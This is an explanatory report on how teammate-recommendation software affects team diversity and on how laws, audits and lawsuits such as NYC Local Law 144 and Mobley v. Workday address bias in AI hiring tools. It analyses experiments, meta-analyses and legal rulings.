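When software recommends teammates, its effect on diversity depends on whom users invite and who accepts, even if its suggestions are free of the biases that models learn from past teams. In the most detailed experiment so far, reordering the suggestions led people to invite more teammates of a different race or gender, but the finished teams were not measurably more diverse.

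### What people do when left to choose

In a 2019 field study, 530 people used an online system to assemble project teams. They first searched for experts and sociable people but were more likely to end up choosing people they already knew, according to *My Dream Team paper accepted at CHI 2019*, a summary from SONIC, a research lab at Northwestern University. The teams were segregated, and a few of them got most of the expertise and social connections.

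Choosing familiar people reduces diversity because people's contacts tend to resemble them. *Teammate Invitation Networks* (Twyman, Newman and colleagues, 2021) studied two groups, totaling 410 people, who sent 1,048 invitations through a teammate recommender. Women's odds of inviting someone were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high if that person was a woman. This preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for recommendations and past collaboration. But people were more likely to have worked with others of the same sex, so inviting former colleagues can produce a less mixed team even if the person inviting them has no preference for men or women.

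This table shows how many times higher a person's odds of an invitation were in each situation.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommended the person | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| The two had worked together before | 17 | 47 |

Recommendations raised the odds only about a third as much between former collaborators as between other people. However, this result did not hold when the researchers counted only the top five suggestions as recommendations.

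The system may also have had less influence than the table indicates. It recommended people who matched what the searcher had asked for, so the searcher might have invited some of them anyway.

MBA students at Harvard Business School showed a similar preference for people like themselves when they chose teams for a start-up course. Calder-Wang, Gompers and Huang (2024) found in *Diversity and Performance in Entrepreneurial Teams* that students were 25% more likely to team up with someone of the same race or gender than random encounters would predict. Having attended the same school raised the likelihood by 17%, and shared work experience by 11%.

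### Four ways to form a team

To find out what recommendations can change, Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms*, compared four ways of forming teams. They recruited 386 people for online sessions of 30 to 50 participants, and 332 of them ended up in 83 teams of four. Each team had 30 minutes to design a campaign to recruit volunteer drivers for cancer patients. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of these methods:

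| | System ignores differences between members | System weighs differences between members |
|---|---|---|
| System assigns people | Random teams | Assigned-diverse teams |
| People choose | Self-assembled teams | Nudged teams |

A *nudge* changes how options appear to steer people's choices without removing any option. The nudge here changed the order of the suggestions.

In both conditions with a choice, participants had ten minutes to form teams. They could see one another's names and any profile photos. Each searcher picked at least two criteria, such as creativity or skill at graphic design, and rated the importance of each from −3 to 3. The system then calculated how well each candidate fitted the search:

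*S* = *α*₁*s*₁ + *α*₂*s*₂ + …

Each *s* is the candidate's score on one criterion, and each *α* is the importance the searcher gave that criterion. The system ranked candidates by *S* for self-assembled teams and by *S* × *H* for nudged teams, where *H* is an estimate of how much variety the candidate would add to the searcher's current team.

Suppose one candidate has a fit score of 0.9 and a variety score of 0.4, and another scores 0.7 on both. The first candidate ranks higher on fit alone. With the nudge, which multiplies the two scores, the second ranks higher, with 0.49 against 0.36. The searcher can still invite either candidate.

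The variety score covered gender, race, ethnicity, age, whether people came from the US or abroad, and how they rated their own skills at six tasks. The system used the Blau index described earlier for categories such as race, and the standard deviation divided by the mean for age and skills.

The formula is a poor measure of useful differences in skill. A team scores 0.5 if two members rate their design skills at 1 and two at 3, but 0.25 if two rate theirs at 3 and two at 5, so the formula treats the less skilled team as twice as diverse. A team of four expert designers and a team of four beginners both score zero.

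### More varied invitations, similar teams

The nudge led participants to invite more of the suggested people who differed from them in race or gender. The invitation rate rose from 6.9% to 10.8% for people of a different race and from 5.8% to 9.8% for people of a different gender. It stayed about the same for people of the same race or gender.

The nudge raised the average number of people of a different gender in the top five suggestions from 1.9 to 2.5, and the number of a different race from 2.5 to 2.9. Users may have invited the people they saw first, so their preferences may not have changed.

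The table shows the teams' results. The diversity score adds up the measures of demographic differences. Ten marketing and communication students, who didn't know how the teams had formed, rated each campaign's creativity from 1 to 5.

| | Teams | Demographic diversity | Creativity compared with self-assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assembled | 25 | 1.51 | – |
| Nudged | 19 | 1.63 | +0.45 |
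| Random | 20 | 1.87 | +0.24 |
| Assigned-diverse | 19 | 2.13 | +0.08 |

Nudged teams were slightly more diverse than self-assembled ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One obstacle was that an invitation created a team only if everyone who received it accepted. The experiment was also far too small to detect a modest effect. It would have needed about 400 teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.12. On these figures, an organisation that cared only about demographic diversity would do better to assign people to teams at random.

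The four methods produced similar mixes of skills. Gomez-Zara and colleagues suggest that people were already looking for teammates with complementary skills, since 49% of their searches were about skills the project needed.

The paper found that nudged teams did the most creative work. Their lead over self-assembled teams was statistically significant, but their lead of about 0.2 points over random teams was not. Greater diversity is a weak explanation for the result, because nudged teams were hardly more diverse than self-assembled ones.

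Differences between sessions could also explain the creativity result. The 386 participants took part in sessions of 30 to 50 people, so each condition probably had only two or three sessions. The analysis of creativity treats the 83 teams as independent, so an unusually talented or lively session could look like an effect of the algorithm.

The assigned-diverse teams had trouble communicating. Their members were named as frequent contacts by about 0.5 fewer teammates, on average, than members of random or self-assembled teams. One member reported having ideas but said, "I felt like they would not have listened to me." Members of random teams communicated about as much as people who had picked their teammates, so the lack of choice, which the researchers partly blame, doesn't explain the problem on its own. Diversity alone doesn't explain it either, because random teams were not significantly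 less diverse than assigned-diverse ones.

### Did anyone notice the nudge?

Gomez-Zara and colleagues report that the nudge worked without users being aware of it. Before the teams started work, the researchers asked participants how varied their teams were. People in the two conditions where the algorithm weighed differences did not report significantly more variety than the others.

This check is indirect because the researchers asked about the team, not the order of the suggestions. Nudged teams were barely more diverse than self-assembled ones, so their members had little to notice. It is still plausible that nobody detected the reordering, since the researchers did not reveal it until the end and each user saw only one version of the list.

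### Why showing a diversity score can backfire

*The Impact of Displaying Diversity Information on the Formation of Self-assembling Teams* (2020), by some of the same researchers, tested a more open approach, in which users are told how much diversity a candidate would add. Summarising that work, Gomez-Zara and colleagues write that visible scores or badges can make people favour similar teammates even more.

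One explanation comes from social-categorisation theory. Gómez-Zará and colleagues explain in their 2020 taxonomy that people sort themselves into groups by shared attributes and set themselves apart from those who don't share them. A badge showing that a candidate would make the team more diverse also marks the candidate as different from the people already on it. Users may also suspect that the system is recommending the person for that difference rather than for their skills.

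In *The Impact of Digital Nudging Techniques*, Vinella, Mosch and colleagues (2022) studied 120 online workers choosing teammates for an innovation project. Workers made more diverse choices when they were shown the team's current diversity score together with personalised recommendations. But priming them with examples that defied stereotypes, or with messages about inclusive multiculturalism, made them less likely to choose teammates from other regions.

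The display in that study combined a score with recommendations, so the recommendations may have caused most of the effect. The order in which teammates appeared also affected people's choices. Together, the two experiments show that an organisation can't assume a diversity label will help, and should test it on its own users first.

### Would a nudge work among colleagues?

None of these experiments reordered suggestions for people choosing colleagues for real projects at work. The laboratory teams did a single creative task and did not work together before or after it. Users knew little about one another beyond names, photos and short profiles, so the order of the list was an unusually important clue.

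At work, people can ask around or invite someone they have worked with before. If recommendations matter less between former collaborators, as Twyman and colleagues found, they would probably have less effect in a small office than in a large company where most employees are strangers. People choosing teammates for a year also have more reason to look past the top of the list for the right person.

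### Do more varied teams do better work?

On average, more diverse teams perform only very slightly better. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports. Demographic diversity, job-related diversity and diversity in how people think each had a positive correlation with performance, but all three correlations were below 0.1.

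Even a correlation of 0.1 would explain only 1% of the variation in performance. At that correlation, about 53% of teams in the more diverse half would perform above the median, compared with 47% in the less diverse half. According to Harrington's *Team diversity and performance*, the analysis also found that how long a team had worked together made little difference. That weakens the argument that diverse teams would perform better if laboratory studies gave them more than 30 minutes.

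Diversity can harm some teams even when the average effect doesn't show it. The Harvard course provides a rare comparison between teams that a computer assigned at random and teams that students chose. Groups of five to seven spent a semester building a start-up, and outside judges ranked the results. In the randomly assigned class, a one-standard-deviation increase in racial and ethnic diversity lowered a team's rank by 9 percentile points. In the three later classes, where students chose their teammates, the effect was about 60% smaller.

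Calder-Wang and colleagues suggest that students who chose teammates of another race often shared career or personal interests with them, which made it easier to work together. This is a reason to recommend teammates rather than assign them. But recommendations might bring together people who have less in common than those who would have chosen each other anyway, which would lose some of the advantage of free choice. The study didn't test recommendations, and it compared students from different years, so something besides the way teams were formed may have changed.

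The results for race may not apply to other kinds of diversity. Calder-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with Dutch undergraduates in which more gender-balanced teams ran better businesses. *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams* (Boudreau, 2024) describes a product-development experiment that varied members' fields of knowledge. The most effective teams had two people from each of two fields, provided both fields were relevant to the problem. Gender-balanced teams showed similar benefits. Boudreau explains these results largely in social terms, because the subgroups within a team mattered as much as its members' knowledge.

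A variety score like the one in the nudging experiment wouldn't capture this, because it rises with differences between members, whether or not their knowledge is relevant to the task.

There is also little evidence that simply assembling diverse teams improves student projects. *Forming and Assessing Student Teams in Software Engineering Courses* found no significant difference between teams that instructors had tried to make diverse and teams that students formed themselves. Instructors formed only nine of the 39 teams, and the researchers did not know how diverse the student-formed teams were, so this is weak evidence either way.

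### Do they feel more inclusive?

In *It's about the process, not the product* (2024), Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 effects from 38,304 teams. Teams with more demographic diversity showed more social categorisation, which can make it harder for members to see themselves as one group. The researchers also expected diverse teams to exchange and discuss more information, but did not find that they did.

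Team members may also not benefit equally from diversity. *Diversity on teams leads to positive outcomes, but not for all individuals* (Gleason, 2019) reports on a survey of 266 members of 105 environmental science teams. People on diverse teams tended to have better experiences, but those who made the teams diverse did not. An organisation that looked only at average satisfaction would miss this difference.

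Being outnumbered is one likely reason women can have less influence in a team. *Why Team Makeup Matters*, a report from Brigham Young University, describes an experiment with students in which women had half as much influence in mostly male groups, even when their answers were closer to the experts' than the men's were. The gap narrowed considerably when women were in the majority or when the researchers made a woman the leader.

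This is a problem for recommenders that maximise diversity on every team, because when there are few women, each team tends to get only one. Keeping women together leaves other teams all male, as happened with the software that grouped engineering students. Making a woman the leader could help without changing who is on the team.

Software can also take existing relationships into account, so that fewer people join a team of strangers. *In search of diverse and connected teams* describes a program that balances diversity against how well members already know one another. But no program can make members listen to each other. In *Synergy from diversity*, a research review, van Knippenberg, Nishii and Dwertmann (2020) conclude that organisations need practices designed to help teams combine different information and perspectives.

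### Is it acceptable to steer people without telling them?

Critics object that a hidden nudge undermines autonomy. Users of the nudged system believed they were choosing freely from suggestions that matched their search, but the order also depended on a goal they hadn't chosen and couldn't see. They couldn't question the goal, or tell whether it served them or only the organisation. Gomez-Zara and colleagues, who raise these concerns about their own system, add that the stakes are higher than in recommending a film because teams affect people's reputations, skills and careers. The people listed can also object that, without their agreement, the system makes some of them less visible and places others near the top partly because of their race or gender.

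One defence of nudging users toward diverse teammates is that any ranking influences whom they choose. A list must have some order, and users tend to choose from the top whether or not the designer has considered diversity. Ranking by fit alone is not neutral, since in this experiment it left people free to favour their own gender. A nudge is also less restrictive than assigning people to teams, because users can still invite anyone.

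This reply justifies having a ranking, but not hiding its purpose. Gomez-Zara and colleagues suggest explaining the adjustment and letting users turn it off. They worry that explaining it might make the nudge less effective, citing research in which disclosing an algorithm's influence weakened that influence but made it seem more legitimate. They also worry that disclosure could cause the same backlash as diversity badges.

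But a platform could tell users that it gives some priority to people who would add variety to a team, without marking which candidates benefited. The backlash in the 2020 experiment came from information about particular people and teams, so it doesn't show that a general announcement would fail. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same reordered list, telling only one of them about the priority rule, and comparing the teams they form.

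## Do laws and audits catch biased tools?

Laws and audits have rarely caught biased tools so far. New York City was the first place to require bias audits of hiring software, but employers largely decide whether the law covers them, and the city has seldom checked. The biggest US lawsuit over AI screening dates from 2023, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated. Most other rules are too new to have a track record. The rules differ mainly in what they require: measuring a tool's results, publishing them, explaining the tool to applicants, or paying damages.

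### Measure and publish: New York's audit law

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess.

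If the tool passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

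The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight needs no audit, although experiments described earlier found that advice can shift people's choices even when they often disagree with it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, says the law does not cover searches of a CV database, because the people in it have not applied for a specific job. A recommender like the one at Jobindex would therefore need no audit even if a New York employer used it. The required calculations also leave out age and disability.

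An audit can combine records from several employers, even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues showed with the pymetrics data that pooled ratios can all pass the four-fifths rule while many individual jobs fail it. Auditors are not allowed to guess applicants' race or sex. If they have too few records, they can use test data, for which the city has set no standards.

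A single ratio can mean little when a group is small. In the city's own worked example, the lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also have left these women out of the calculation, because the rules allow this for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

This law does not require the employer to act on a bad result. The employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

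### Few audits and few checks

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An outsider can't tell whether the rest broke the law, because some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to put the tool outside the law's definition.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their results, because a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. An employer that publishes nothing is at risk only if the city investigates. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe up to $374,000.

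The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings that December. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors made test complaints to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department received only two complaints about these tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026).

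City staff checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors later checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, with matters such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the data used. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations. All 32 companies had published something, so neither review could have found an employer that ignored the law altogether.

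The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it mostly waits for complaints and receives hardly any. It also cited limited resources, and in earlier testimony it had acknowledged that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, which are the changes most likely to expose employers that publish nothing.

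New York City may now be better able to investigate hiring tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a city department with a larger budget, more staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

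### Explain: notices in the states and the EU

Other laws put more emphasis on telling people about a tool, or make clear that existing discrimination law applies to it.

| Rule | What it requires or changes | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | Apply state discrimination law to automated tools; employers must keep related records for four years | October 2025 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | Employers must give notice of AI use and may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect | January 2026 |
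| Connecticut's SB 5 | Employers cannot defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool | October 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Notice before use, information on request and, in some cases, a right to opt out | January 2027 |
| Connecticut's SB 5, further duties | Notice of the tool's purpose, data and methods of assessment | October 2027 |

Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe the Illinois amendments. Under Connecticut's law, the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but an employer that tested its tool can still be liable (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

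Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 before its main duties took effect. Mills attributes the reasonable-care duty to the new act but may be describing the old one, so employers would need to check the new act's text to see whether it includes that duty.

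Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that experts partly blame the small number of lawsuits on applicants not knowing when employers use AI. Notices address that problem, but an applicant learns from a notice only that a tool exists. To discover that it passes fewer women, she would need the selection rates for everyone else.

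An explanation of her own result may not help much either. Karvonen and Marks found that a model's stated reasons can leave out race and sex even when changing the applicant's name changes its decision. A lawsuit against another vendor, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, may show whether applicants can get more information. According to Mills, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold's tools profile and score applicants without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer-reporting law.

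The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further and treats AI used in recruitment and staff management as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Employers must tell candidates when they use such a system, and people significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so a developer could follow all its procedures and still sell a tool that selects women at half the rate of men. EU discrimination law might still forbid an employer from using that tool.

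These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those for hiring tools to December 2027 at the latest. The August 2026 date stands unless an amendment has changed it, so employers would need to check which date applies. Even on the original timetable, the duties would have applied for only four months, which is too short to judge whether they work.

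### Pay damages: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his application (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

US employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Mobley had not applied to work at Workday. His lawyers first argued that Workday was an employment agency. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected that argument because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated advancing and rejecting applicants to it. If this theory succeeds at trial, applicants could sue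 one vendor over a pattern spread across many employers, each of which sees only its own applicants.

So far, the judge, Rita Lin, has decided only which claims can go forward and who can join them.

| Date | What the court decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Workday can be sued as an agent | Whether employers really delegated decisions to it |
| May 2025 | People alleging age discrimination can join a nationwide collective action | Whether the tools disadvantaged older applicants |
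| June 2026 | The California claims and the disability claim can proceed | Whether Workday broke either law |
| July 2026 | Workday cannot appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring age disparate-impact claims | Whether an appeal court will later agree with that ruling |

A collective action resembles a class action, except that people must opt in (Holland & Knight, 2025). In the June 2026 ruling, Lin held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants from other states who sought jobs outside California. Her reason was that Workday allegedly took part in the misconduct "from its California headquarters" (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants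 because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* records the refusal of an immediate appeal.

Workday calls the allegations false. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. Software that ignores protected traits can still discriminate through proxies for them. The disability claim alleges that Workday's software used such proxies, but no court has found that it did.

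The plaintiffs asked to expand the case into a class action in 2026, as Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's main arguments:

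- Employers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge whether Workday acted as an agent only job by job.
- The case concerns three features, which two companies built using different data and which each customer sets up for itself.
- There is no evidence that the tools scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had handed over did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
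- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. Most applications end in rejection or silence whether or not the employer uses AI, so rejections from both kinds of employer are weak evidence. A better test would be whether older applicants do worse, relative to younger ones, at employers that switched the features on than at employers that didn't. That test requires applicants' ages, which New York's audits could not supply because they don't have to cover age.

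The argument that many members were never scored is stronger. To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, but applicants usually can't see whether an employer had turned those features on. Sellers reports that Workday's software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, but that figure doesn't show how many of them the AI features had assessed.

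Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, members of the collective would have to sue individually, according to Mills. Few people are likely to pay for a statistical expert to challenge one rejected application, so the procedural ruling could determine whether anyone ever examines the tools' results.

### When a correction may break the law

An employer that discovers adverse impact might think of lowering the pass mark for the group that does worse. US law restricts this too.

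In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that causes less disparity.

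Congress wrote this test into Title VII in 1991. The same act made it illegal to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A lower pass mark for women on an assessment like the pymetrics games would clearly break this rule. Equal selection, which often has the same effect, carries a similar risk. So do recalibrating separately for each group and re-ranking by sex. It is less clear whether a model's rating of a CV counts as a "test". Even if it doesn't, treating applicants differently because of their sex can still be disparate treatment.

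A safer approach, which pymetrics tried, is to compare several models before using any, and choose one that predicts performance well with a smaller disparity. The developer uses race and sex to test the models, but then applies the same model and pass mark to every applicant.

An employer that finds a disparity in its annual audit takes less legal risk by improving the model for future applicants than by discarding or changing the scores of people it has already assessed. This follows from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. The city of New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam, then discarded the results because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who would have gained from the results. It held that the city needed strong evidence that using the exam would have made it liable for disparate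 impact, and that a statistical gap alone was not enough. But the Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to every group while they are designing it.

### Washington's retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The government is also considering rescinding the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

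An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. But they lose the help of the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins. A rejected applicant usually has no way to calculate a selection rate. Disparate impact is also the legal theory best suited to software, because it doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate.

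The agency still pursues disparate treatment, and its leadership has made diversity programmes that favour particular groups an enforcement priority. At the federal level, an employer may therefore face more legal risk from re-ranking candidates by sex than from using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6. In Illinois, the same tool could break state law. A company that hires nationally has to satisfy both federal and Illinois law, so choosing a less discriminatory model before use is more attractive than adjusting a model's output.

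### Do the rules reach team-selection tools?

New York's law applies to hiring and promotion, so it does not cover a tool that only picks project members from existing staff, unless a place on the team amounts to a promotion. The law therefore does not require employers to publish figures on who gets onto projects or who gets which role.

General discrimination law is broader. Title VII covers the terms, conditions and privileges of employment, and in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge assignments. A police sergeant said her department had transferred her out of an intelligence unit because she was a woman. Her rank and pay stayed the same, but the Court held that she had to show only some harm to the terms or conditions of her job, not significant harm. A female employee might meet that standard if software assigned her to interface design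 because of her name, as language models did with fictitious students, and the assignment left her worse off at work. The students in that experiment would have no such claim because they were not employees. The Illinois ban on discriminatory AI also covers the terms and conditions of employment.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming team-selection tools. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, which probably covers software that assigns roles by personality. It is less clear whether the list covers software that only suggests teammates for users to choose from.
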